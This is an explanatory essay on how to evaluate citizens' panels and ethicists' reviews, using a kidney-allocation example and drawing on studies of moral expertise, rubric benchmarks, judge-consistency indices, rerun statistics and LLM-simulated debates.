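A former drinker can tell the organisers that the briefing describes addiction badly, something no registry would show. But people with the same experience can disagree about what follows from it, as women who had considered an abortion did in Moral Graph Elicitation. Patients in the queue also stand to gain or lose from the rule, which is why Rawls would have used their knowledge but excluded their judgments about the rule. If the aim is legitimacy, their stake is the reason to ask them, because they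 have to live with the decision.

Only some parts of checking a panel's reasoning take moral expertise. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing the considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. A reviewer who disagrees with the panel can still see whether its recommendation follows from the weights it chose, but judging the weights takes moral expertise. Noticing a missing consideration, such as a rule's effect on donors, takes some moral sense, but once a reviewer has pointed it out, other people can usually see for themselves that it matters.

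### Are moral philosophers better judges?

Peter Singer defended moral expertise in *Moral Experts* (1972) against C. D. Broad, who had held that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the general public lacks. Singer argued that someone who knows the concepts and arguments, and has ample time to gather information and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who lacks these advantages. Philosophers also know the standard objections to each position, so they are less likely to accept an argument that someone refuted long ago.

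Singer's argument is plausible, but it also applies to the panel. After two days with doctors and patients, a panel member may know more about transplants, and may have spent more time on the question, than an ethicist who has just received the file. The ethicist's only advantage would then be skill with arguments.

David Archard, in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011), doubts that this skill produces better verdicts. He argues that philosophers build their theories from common-sense moral judgments and have to answer to them, so they can't claim to know a morality that other people don't. A defender of philosophers' expertise might compare them to linguists, who rely on ordinary speakers yet know things about grammar that the speakers can't state. But linguists don't speak the language more correctly than everyone else, so the comparison supports asking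 philosophers to explain and criticise moral reasoning more than it supports deferring to their conclusions.

Sarah McGrath raised a further problem in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). People who can't forecast the weather can still find out which forecasters are good by waiting to see whether it rains. Nobody can check an ethicist's record this way, so organisers have to rely on credentials or other ethicists' opinions. If examiners and hiring committees favour people whose moral views seem sensible to them, ethicists will tend to agree with one another whether or not they are right. This circular selection happens before the organisers choose anybody.

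Credentials are better evidence of skill with arguments, because an examiner can recognise a well-argued essay even if she rejects its conclusion. Psychologists have also measured related skills on tasks with checkable answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) review one study in which philosophers did better than other people on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence.

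### Philosophers and irrelevant details

Even without knowing which moral verdicts are correct, researchers can test whether irrelevant details affect people's verdicts. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that such details sway lay people. Some philosophers responded with the expertise defence, which holds that we shouldn't assume the same of trained philosophers until someone has tested them. Tobia et al. point out that the defence works only if philosophers' moral intuitions differ from other people's and are also better, in that they depend less on irrelevant factors.

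Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether philosophers' moral judgments depend less than other people's on the order in which they read pairs of familiar cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. Someone can save them in one case by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing one person into its path. People who read the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two actions alike. The order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups.

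The order of the cases also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, on which using a person's death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. So an ethicist who defends a verdict by citing a principle may hold that principle partly because of which case she read first.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Each also chose between two programmes for a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and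 the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. People usually prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

The researchers made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics, and the delay didn't reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who knew these cases, said they already had a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on the issue.

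Other results are mixed. Tobia and two colleagues asked philosophers and lay people to judge cases described as happening to themselves or to someone else. The switch affected both groups about equally but in opposite directions, so the philosophers' intuitions differed but were no better. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and lay people for five biases, as they describe in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous. Both groups were biased overall, but the ethicists were less biased in two of the five tests, including one that switched between saving and killing.

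These experiments count against deferring to a philosopher's quick reaction to a case. They are less relevant to a week-long written review, because 15 seconds is not much time to reflect and a reviewer can read both descriptions side by side. Organisers can still check for order effects by having half the ethicists read the majority's page first and half read the minority's page first, then comparing the two groups' judgments.

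### When lay readers judge the philosophers

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared the moral reasoning as well as the verdicts of moral philosophers, lay people and six AI models. They all wrote answers to 12 new scenarios that buried the morally important features among irrelevant details. They identified the features that mattered, divided 100 points of weight among them, gave reasons, drew a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. Then 586 lay assessors read pairs of answers and chose the better one for each of these five skills.

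To turn the choices into scores, Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each group $i$ a score $\beta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}.$$

With lay people's score set to zero, philosophers scored 0.10 for drawing a clear conclusion, the highest of any group. An assessor would therefore prefer a philosopher's answer to a lay person's about 52.5% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. Philosophers did not significantly outperform lay people on any of the five skills.

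The researchers had predicted the opposite result, and their design may have hidden a difference. They chose the best answer to each scenario from three philosophers and from roughly four to six lay people, so the lay side had more chances to produce a good one. Only nine philosophers' answers made the final set. A bigger problem is that the assessors were lay people. If philosophers notice things that most people miss, most assessors would miss them too. Philosophers would have been no better as assessors, since they might have preferred answers written in their own style.

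The AI results also bear on what reviewers should be given. In an earlier experiment with published scenarios that made the moral features obvious, four of the six models beat lay people at identifying what mattered. On the new scenarios, three of the six did significantly worse than lay people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means its chance of beating a lay person's answer fell from about 53% to 41%. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. But the same concern applies to human reviewers. An ethicist who receives a two-page summary of the kidney panel's reasons sees only the considerations that somebody chose to include, so organisers who want her to notice omissions should send the transcripts and the briefing as well.

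### Philosophers' rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy to write rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria per dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A rubric for the kidney question might give +3 to an answer that considers whether addiction limits a person's choices, and −2 to one that assumes without evidence that former drinkers will drink again. An AI judge checks whether an answer meets each criterion and combines the weights into a score.

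Chiu and colleagues tested agreement by having two experts decide independently whether answers from three AI models met the criteria. They measured it with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The experts reached 0.75, or three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This shows that philosophers can agree on whether an answer mentions a consideration. It doesn't show that they would have picked the same considerations, because one expert wrote each rubric and another reviewed and edited it. To measure that, two philosophers would have to write rubrics for the same case without seeing each other's work.

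People can agree much more on one part of a moral question than on another. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged the same 100 dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92), but only weakly on which action was right (kappas of 0.32 and 0.36). One pair gave the same answer about the right action 65% of the time, when guessing would have produced about 50%. The annotators may not have been philosophers, but the gap fits the distinction between checking a consideration and checking a verdict.

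Zhu and Lazar found reason to doubt that the rubrics represent a consensus. Chiu and colleagues had told their experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, not criteria tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the criteria against that instruction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the proposed changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 AI models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This suggests that the philosophers had often marked answers down for not making a point in the way they preferred, and that review by a second expert hadn't prevented it.

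Another possibility is that the rewriting made the criteria too easy. Afterwards, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Perhaps the two reason about morality almost equally well, as Zhu and Lazar suspect, or perhaps the rewritten criteria are too easy to show a difference. Letting AI models decide which of the philosophers' criteria were faulty is also awkward, although GPT-5.4 doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since its score rose by 19.6 points, close to the average rise of 18.4.

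Zhu and Lazar also had AI models write their own rubrics for 100 of the cases. The three strongest models' rubrics covered between 84% and 89% of what the philosophers' rubrics contained. But those of LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%, which suggests that a long enough list of sensible points will cover most of a rubric. We can't judge how good 89% is without knowing how much of one philosopher's rubric a second philosopher would cover.

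Whatever their faults, the rubrics seem to be neutral between verdicts. For 30 of the dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues had one group of experts write a strong argument for one action and another group write one for the alternative. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. A measure of reasoning should be neutral in this way, but it follows that a high score is no evidence for the verdict. The kidney panel's majority and its minority could both score 0.55, although at most one of them can be right about what the rule should be.

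A verdict alone also doesn't show a reviewer's reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, annotators who judged an action wrong also had to choose their reasons from ten moral principles, such as harm, justice, freedom and reparation. Organisers could ask ethicists to do the same. One ethicist may approve of ignoring past drinking because punishing people for an illness is unjust, and another because drinkers would otherwise lie to their doctors and come to harm. The two would disagree if a blood test could reliably detect past drinking, because lying would then be pointless and the second ethicist would lose their reason for approving.

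### Reasonable instead of correct

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), the moral philosophers and computer scientists Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar propose that tests of AI models stop looking for correct verdicts in most cases. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared a model's judgments with reference answers from crowd workers or experts. They object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is usually no single right answer to compare with, except in extreme cases.

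They would instead ask a judge to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society ask of one another. A reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Other people can then predict what the judge will do and hold it to the reasons it has given, even if they disagree with its conclusions.

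Much of this applies well to panels. If the kidney panel ignores past drinking but would give heavy smokers lower priority, a reviewer can ask what justifies the difference without having a view on the right policy for either group. The panel could fail this test by having no good answer.

The acceptable range is harder to define because someone has to decide where it ends, and if ethicists decide, the problem of choosing ethicists comes up again. The problem is milder here, because people who disagree about the best rule may still agree that some rules are unacceptable. But both answers to the kidney question probably fall inside the range. If so, the test can identify a panel that endorses a monstrous rule, but it can't show that the panel's 44% improves on the poll's 62%.

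The panel wrote a page of reasons and the poll collected none, but a poll that asks only for yes or no will fail the requirement to give reasons however wise its respondents are. A fair comparison would need reasons from the public too, written up as well as the panel's.

### Ranking judges without an answer key

Since reviewers differ in quality, organisers may want to know which of them to trust. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed an index for this in 2003, building on an idea of the statistician William Cochran, and it now carries all three names. A good judge tells different cases apart and gives the same case the same answer when it comes round again. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index divides the first ability, *discrimination*, by the failure of the second, *inconsistency*:

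$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}} = \frac{\dfrac{k}{n-1}\sum_i (\bar{x}_i - \bar{x})^2}{\dfrac{1}{n(k-1)}\sum_i \sum_j (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i)^2}.$$

Here a judge rates $n$ cases $k$ times each, $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th rating of case $i$, $\bar{x}_i$ is the judge's average rating of that case, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all ratings. With many cases, a judge who rated at random would score about 1.

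Suppose two reviewers, Moss and Pike, each rate four patients' priority for a kidney on a scale from 0 to 10, in January and again in March. Moss weighs medical need and time on the waiting list, and finds some cases hard. Pike gives high ratings to patients from his own ethnic group and low ratings to everyone else.

| Patient | Moss, January | Moss, March | Pike, January | Pike, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
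| A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Moss's average ratings for the four patients are 7.5, 6, 3.5 and 5, which gives a discrimination of 5.67. Her inconsistency is 1.25, so her index is about 4.5. Pike's discrimination is 40.1 and his inconsistency is 0.125, so his index is 321. Pike, the bigot, therefore scores about 70 times higher than Moss as a judge.

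Weiss and Shanteau did not claim otherwise. They treated a high score as necessary for expertise, not sufficient, because someone can apply a bad rule with perfect consistency. The index is therefore more useful for excluding judges than for choosing them. If an ethicist rates the same patient 8 in January and 2 in March without being able to explain why, her single rating of the panel's verdict is worth very little. (If she can explain why, she may have learned something, and the index will penalise her for it.)

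The choice of cases can also decide the result. Suppose the organisers test reviewers on patients who differ only in how much they used to drink. A reviewer who thinks past drinking is irrelevant gives every patient the same rating, so her discrimination is zero. A reviewer who gives lower ratings to patients who drank more gets a high score. The organisers would then find that the most expert reviewers favour lowering drinkers' priority, but only because reviewers who disagreed could not score well on these cases.

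### Seven for the reasoning, five for the verdict

Suppose the health service sends the panel's page to ten ethicists it chose in advance, and this time it drops nobody. It asks them separately about the reasoning and the verdict. Seven approve the reasoning and five approve the verdict, so at least two ethicists think the panel argued well for a conclusion they don't accept.

The seven approvals are evidence that the page contains no blunder that a trained critic would notice quickly. Noticing one takes skill with arguments, which philosophers probably have, rather than moral expertise. With only ten ethicists, the true share who would approve could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. As with the fresh sample, the organisers should also find out how many would approve the minority's page. They could also send some ethicists a page with a deliberate error in it, and if seven in ten approve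 that, the ethicists weren't reading carefully. The three refusals may be more useful than the seven approvals, because anyone can check an objection once an ethicist has written it down.

The five approvals of the verdict are no evidence either way, even if ethicists do have moral expertise. Suppose each ethicist judges independently and has a probability $p$ of being right. If $k$ of $n$ ethicists approve the verdict, the odds that it is correct are multiplied by

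$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n}.$$

When five of ten ethicists approve a verdict, the odds that it is right stay the same, whatever the probability $p$ that each ethicist judges correctly. If seven had approved and $p$ were 0.6, the odds would have risen about fivefold, taking someone from 50% confidence to 84%. But no study has shown that $p$ is above one half for ethicists on questions like this, and ten people with similar training who read the same page don't judge independently.

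The even split also does not show what the public would think after full consideration, because ethicists are not representative of the public. Of the 53 experts who wrote the MoReBench rubrics, nearly three-quarters were men and more than half were American. As for legitimacy, the split is mainly a reason for the health service not to claim that experts support its decision.

The health service might learn more by sending the briefing to two transplant doctors and a few former drinkers. If a doctor finds that it overstated how long former drinkers keep a new kidney, the organisers can give members the corrected figure and ask them to vote again. If the members who switched from yes to no then switch back, the organisers will have found a mistake in the verdict without relying on anyone's moral expertise.

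## Agreement between repeated runs

If a doctor corrects the briefing and the kidney panel votes again, some members may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the correction. To measure the correction's effect, the organisers need to know how much the votes would have changed without it. They could find out with a *rerun*, which repeats the same process on the same question, with the same or different people.

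The health service could repeat four things, and a disagreement would mean something different in each case:

| What the organisers repeat | What stays the same | What a disagreement would show |
|---|---|---|
| The question, to the same person | The person and the case | The person is unsure, indifferent, or has changed their mind |
| The discussion, with the same group | The members and the method | The verdict depends on accidents of the conversation, such as who spoke first |
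| The whole process, with a new group | The briefing, the staff and the method | Chance in who was picked, accidents of the conversation, or both |
| The question, by a new method | The question and the population | At least one method affects the answer, or the two measure different things |

### Asking the same person again

The most relevant evidence on individuals comes from two studies of how people choose between kidney patients. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and, in one of the two experiments, how much they used to drink. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and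 their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

Only 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second answered enough questions for the researchers to analyse. When nearly everyone preferred the same patient, people almost always repeated their choice. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual choice about 10% to 18% of the time. These departures were probably not slips, because participants in the second experiment had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair, compared with 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. Such inconsistency isn't limited to kidney allocation. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 8% to 20% of people changed their minds about whether to sacrifice some people to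 save others.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version. Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, and the analysis covers only them. Each patient now had eight features, including the number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and the six repeated pairs appeared twice per session. For each person $i$ and repeated pair $S$, the researchers calculated

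$$\text{RS}(S;i) = \frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ chose their usual patient in } S}{\text{number of times } i \text{ saw } S}.$$

*Response stability* is the share of times a person made their usual choice when shown the same pair of patients repeatedly. It ranges from 0.5, when they chose each patient equally often, to 1, when they always chose the same one. Someone who saw a pair ten times and picked patient A eight times scores 0.8. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

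A person with a score of 0.8 still contradicts themselves fairly often. If their answers on different days are independent, the probability that any two match is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so a researcher who polled them twice would get contradictory answers about a third of the time.

Wavering on this scale could account for many individual switches within the kidney panel, but probably not for the fall in its total from 31 yes votes to 22. If each of the 50 members had an 18% chance of switching for no reason, about nine would switch, but they would go in both directions and mostly cancel out, so the total would probably change by only a few votes. For the same reason, a large poll can give almost the same total every time even though many respondents contradict themselves.

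### Moral change or noise

A changed answer isn't always an error. A participant may understand what she cares about better at her sixtieth pair of patients than at her first, and refinement is meant to produce changes like that. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow such changes and ignore those due to tiredness or mood, but response stability can't distinguish them. Suppose two people each judge the same pair in five sessions. One chooses A, A, A, B, B and the other chooses A, B, A, A, B. The first seems to have changed her mind and the second seems unable to decide, but both have a response stability of 0.6. Even the orderly pattern is weak evidence of a change of mind, because one in five random orderings of three As and two Bs has only a single switch.

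The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then compared the models' predictions for the same random pairs. Predictions from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Boerstler and colleagues had made a similar comparison in their second experiment. Models of the same person from two sessions agreed on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the method itself, since models fitted to a simulated participant who perfectly followed one rule agreed only 88.6% of the time.

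Keswani and colleagues then divided people by whether their answers and their models were stable. The 147 people who were stable on both measures tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out which features mattered to them, or grown tired of reading all eight. Another 153 people, unstable on both measures, kept using many features but changed the weights from one session to the next, perhaps because they had no settled view or because they treated every case separately. Keswani and colleagues say that nobody can tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and that future studies should also collect people's reasons.

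Models trained on each person's own choices made wrong predictions up to 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people with unstable answers than for the 147 with stable ones. If the unstable group was still learning, a developer training an AI system on their answers should wait and use the later ones, but if they were guessing, the later answers are no better than the earlier ones.

Some inconsistency may not reflect a change of view. Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were least stable when their other choices suggested they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Someone who thinks two patients deserve a kidney equally can pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without contradicting herself. Researchers also learn most about where someone draws the line from these close calls, so they have to rely on the least stable answers.

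For the kidney panel, the organisers could ask members the question three times before the weekend, a few days apart, and record their reasons each time. A member who said yes on all three occasions and then no after hearing the doctors has probably changed her mind. A member who had already gone back and forth tells the organisers very little, whichever way he votes at the end. (Their reasons need some caution too, since people can sincerely defend answers they never gave.)

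### Reconvening the same group

Rerunning a discussion with the same people is harder, because they remember what they decided and may want to look consistent. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, got around this by having participants deliberate online under pseudonyms and then changing the pseudonyms. The same jury could then meet again on a similar case without knowing that it had met before.

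Juries were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected early remarks to lead the same people to deliberate differently each time. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, the study had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, and juries matched their earlier decisions about 63% of the time. When the researchers combined the votes of people who had not deliberated together, the resulting verdicts matched only about 46% of the time.

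Small groups that only vote can be erratic because one person's switch can reverse a close result. Suppose five people split three to two, and each has a 15% chance of changing their vote if asked again. The majority would reverse about 29% of the time. If a discussion first brings all five to the same side, and each still has a 15% chance of changing, the majority would reverse only about 3% of the time.

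Hu and colleagues report that part of the effect of discussion in their juries was to strengthen the majority that existed at the start. The juries' consistency is therefore weak evidence that they decided well, since discussion would strengthen a mistaken initial majority as readily as a correct one. A process that only strengthened initial majorities would reproduce raw opinion with more confidence. The kidney panel's majority instead changed from yes to no, but the organisers have no evidence that a repeat run would produce the same change.

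### A second panel of fifty

The health service now recruits 50 new people by the same lottery and gives them the same briefing, witnesses and staff. At the end, 26 of them (52%) say that past heavy drinking should lower a patient's priority. The first panel ended at 44%, so the two majorities disagree.

The votes themselves are compatible. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

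where $p$ is the share who say yes and $n$ is the number of people. This is where the 14 points for a panel of 50 and the three for a poll of 1,000 come from. The margin on the difference between two panels of 50 is larger still, at about 20 points, and the observed difference is eight. If both panels came from a public in which exactly 48% would say yes after such a weekend, a gap this wide or wider would appear almost half the time. To have a good chance of telling a true 44% from a true 52%, the health service would need about 600 people on each panel.

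Majorities are especially fragile because a small change can carry a vote across the halfway line. Suppose that 55% of the whole population would say yes after the full process. If we break ties by tossing a coin, a random panel of 50 has a yes majority about 76% of the time. Two such panels reach the same majority when both say yes or both say no, which happens with probability

$$0.76^2 + 0.24^2 \approx 0.64.$$

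Two coins match half the time, so this is a modest level of agreement. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of support:

| Support in the population | A panel of 50 shows a yes majority | Two panels of 50 agree | Two polls of 1,000 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 55% | 76% | 64% | over 99% |
| 60% | 92% | 86% | over 99% |
| 65% | 99% | 97% | over 99% |

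Anyone who chose between raw and refined opinion by repeatability would therefore usually choose raw opinion, because polling 1,000 people costs much less than giving 1,000 people a weekend with doctors. Polls can include more people, which makes their results more repeatable but doesn't make the answers any better. A fairer comparison would draw random groups of 50 from the poll and measure how much their results vary. If panels vary more than those groups do, the extra variation comes from the process.

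Organisers should compare the percentages in favour across runs, because comparing majorities can mislead. Two random groups of 50 from a public that is 62% in favour have the same majority about 92% of the time. If deliberation brings the public to 48%, two panels of 50 have the same majority only about 52% of the time, even if each panel measures the new opinion without bias. The majority is less repeatable because opinion has moved closer to an even split, which may well be what the public would reach after full consideration.

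In percentage terms, the second panel's result supports the first's. The two panels together cast 48 yes votes out of 100, which is 14 points below the poll's 62%, with a margin of error of about ten points on the difference. The organisers therefore have reasonable evidence that people who go through this process are less inclined to penalise past drinkers than people who answer a poll, but none about which side the majority would take if the whole public went through it.

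These calculations treat the 50 votes as independent, which is too generous because the members have spent two days influencing one another. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how much more alike two members of the same panel are than two members of different panels. Even a value of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in a discussion, reduces a panel of 50 to the equivalent of 14 or 15 independent people, and the margin of error grows from 14 points to about 26. Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from one panel, since there is no other panel to compare it with. This is a good reason to run several small panels in place of one large one.

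### Three juries on wind farms

Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* that researchers usually study a single minipublic, so nobody knows whether another group would have reached similar opinions. The team ran three citizens' juries in Scotland in 2013 and 2014, with 47 people in all. Each jury considered what principles should govern decisions about wind farms, with the same two-day programme and the same facilitators. The host towns differed in their experience of wind farms, and two of the five witnesses at Coldstream were different from those at the other juries.

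Jurors filled in the same questionnaire at four points. On support for wind power and energy policy, where scores run from −12 to 12, the averages were:

| Jury | Local wind farms | Start | After the witnesses | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberfeldy (18 people) | Large one operating | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.28 |
| Coldstream (15 people) | None | 2.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (14 people) | One proposed | 0.43 | −6.57 | −8.21 |

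All three juries became less favourable, including on the researchers' other two scales, which covered wind farms in the area and the planning of wind farms. The runs agreed on the direction of change but not on the final opinion, since two juries ended mildly in favour and the third ended strongly opposed. The juries' averages were about four points apart at the start and more than ten at the end.

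Sampling error does not explain the final gap between Helensburgh and Coldstream. The difference between the two juries was small enough to be chance at the start, but by the end it was nearly five times its standard error. The juries responded differently to much the same programme, and three towns are too few to show why. Residents of Helensburgh faced a proposed wind farm, and a nearby nuclear submarine base was a major employer there. Some jurors favoured nuclear power, as did one of the witnesses.

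Recruitment also went wrong in Helensburgh. Ten of the 14 jurors were men, and the recruitment company found that most of those who failed to turn up were moderate supporters of wind power. The one juror who consistently supported wind farms reported feeling like "the only one" throughout. Thompson and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains the result, but note that some Helensburgh jurors became more supportive. If Helensburgh had hosted the only jury, the organisers would have reported strong opposition to wind power after careful deliberation, and might not have suspected that absences had affected the verdict.

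In Helensburgh and Coldstream, opinions shifted most while the jurors were listening to and questioning witnesses, before the formal deliberation. An earlier jury of 12 people in Far North Queensland, Australia, and citizens' assemblies in Canada had shown the same pattern. This agreement between different methods and countries is good evidence about when people change their minds in such events, but not about whether their new opinions are better.

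Separating the effect of place from the effect of discussion requires random assignment, which was impossible between Scottish towns. Thompson and colleagues describe an American study that randomly assigned 2,793 people to small tables in 19 town halls. The kidney panel could likewise divide its members among several rooms by lot. Differences between rooms would then come from chance or from what happened inside them, not from geography or recruitment.

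Some legal scholars welcome variation between juries. Abramson describes Heather Gerken's distinction between *first-order diversity*, where each jury mirrors the community, and *second-order diversity*, where juries differ from one another so that different groups take turns in control. On this view, three juries with three verdicts share power better than three identical juries. The argument concerns legitimacy, and it works best where many juries decide many cases. It does not help a patient whose place in a national kidney queue depends on whether the health service adopted the 44% panel or the 52% panel.

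### Limits on trust

Disagreement between repeated runs limits how far anyone should trust a process. Two runs that give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right. So if runs disagree 36% of the time, as two panels do when support is 55%, at least 18% of all verdicts must be wrong, however careful the members are. Here "right" can mean morally correct, or matching the view most of the public would hold after full consideration.

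High agreement between repeated runs does not guarantee that the judgments are good, because a strongly biased process can also give consistent results. For example, a health service that always copied last year's rules for allocating kidneys would reach the same result every time, even if those rules were bad.

The ceiling also limits how precise a result can be. Suppose the health service scores patients out of 100, and one panel recommends deducting seven points for past heavy drinking while another recommends three. The organisers could defend a small deduction as the result the panels share, but they could not justify choosing seven points over five. If the panels rank ten considerations and the third and fourth change places between runs, the ranking should show those two as tied.

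Deliberately changed reruns are more useful still, because they can show whether the result depends on features of the process that should not matter. The health service could run four panels of 50, with two facilitators, Reid and Shaw, each running one panel for each order of witnesses. Reid's panels end at 40% with the doctors speaking first and 44% with the patients speaking first. Shaw's end at 58% and 54%. Both witness orders average 49%, but Reid's panels average 42% and Shaw's 56%. That 14-point gap is about as large as chance might produce, so it doesn't prove that a facilitator is steering the discussion, but it gives the organisers a reason to listen to the recordings. They would not have seen the gap if Reid had run all four panels.

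### Simulated panels

Four human panels are expensive, but a language model can be used to simulate 50 citizens as often as anyone likes. A researcher could run the kidney question a thousand times overnight and report a margin of error of a fraction of a point, but all the runs would share one model, with the same training and slant. The formula for effective sample size applies here too, with runs in place of people. If half of the variation in the results comes from factors common to all the runs ($\rho = 0.5$), a thousand runs carry about as much information as two independent ones.

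Reruns can still measure how steady the model is. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where users decide who is at fault, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. In one format, two models answered at the same time, then read each other's explanations and could revise their verdicts, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 debated each of the other models on the same posts. Before seeing its opponent's answer, it cleared the poster in 78.8% of the disputes in one experiment and 84.9% in the other, so it must have judged at least 6% of the posts differently.

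The models also differed greatly in how often they revised their verdicts after a disagreement. GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 3.1% of disputes when paired with Claude and 0.6% when paired with Gemini, while Gemini revised 41.2% of its verdicts when paired with GPT-4.1. So when GPT-4.1 and Gemini reached agreement after a dispute, Gemini had nearly always changed its verdict. A researcher who reran that debate many times would find a stable consensus, but much of the stability would come from how rarely GPT-4.1 revises its verdicts.

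The models behaved differently when they answered in turn and could read the verdicts already given in that round. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated each model's *inertia*, its tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and its *conformity*, its tendency to choose a verdict that others had already given. GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed much more than Claude did, and their verdicts depended strongly on speaking order. GPT-4.1 had seemed immovable in simultaneous debate, and rerunning that format would not have revealed that earlier answers could sway it. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

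*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, used language models to write life stories for simulated people. An AI agent then interviewed each person and represented them in a group discussion. In 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the simulated people were so easy to satisfy that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. If these discussions had been counted as repeated runs, they would have appeared to agree strongly, but the researchers took the result as a sign that the task was too easy and switched to one that forced a trade-off.

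In the new task, agents divided a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Anthis and colleagues measured an agent's success by how close the group's budget came to the one its simulated person wanted:

$$100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{4} \left|p_j^{\text{person}} - p_j^{\text{group}}\right|.$$

If the person wanted to spend 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on the four priorities and the group settled on 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the score is 90. Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence when they spoke later, wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, or stated their preferences as numbers. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than any of the other four models representing people, and Mistral Large had less. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

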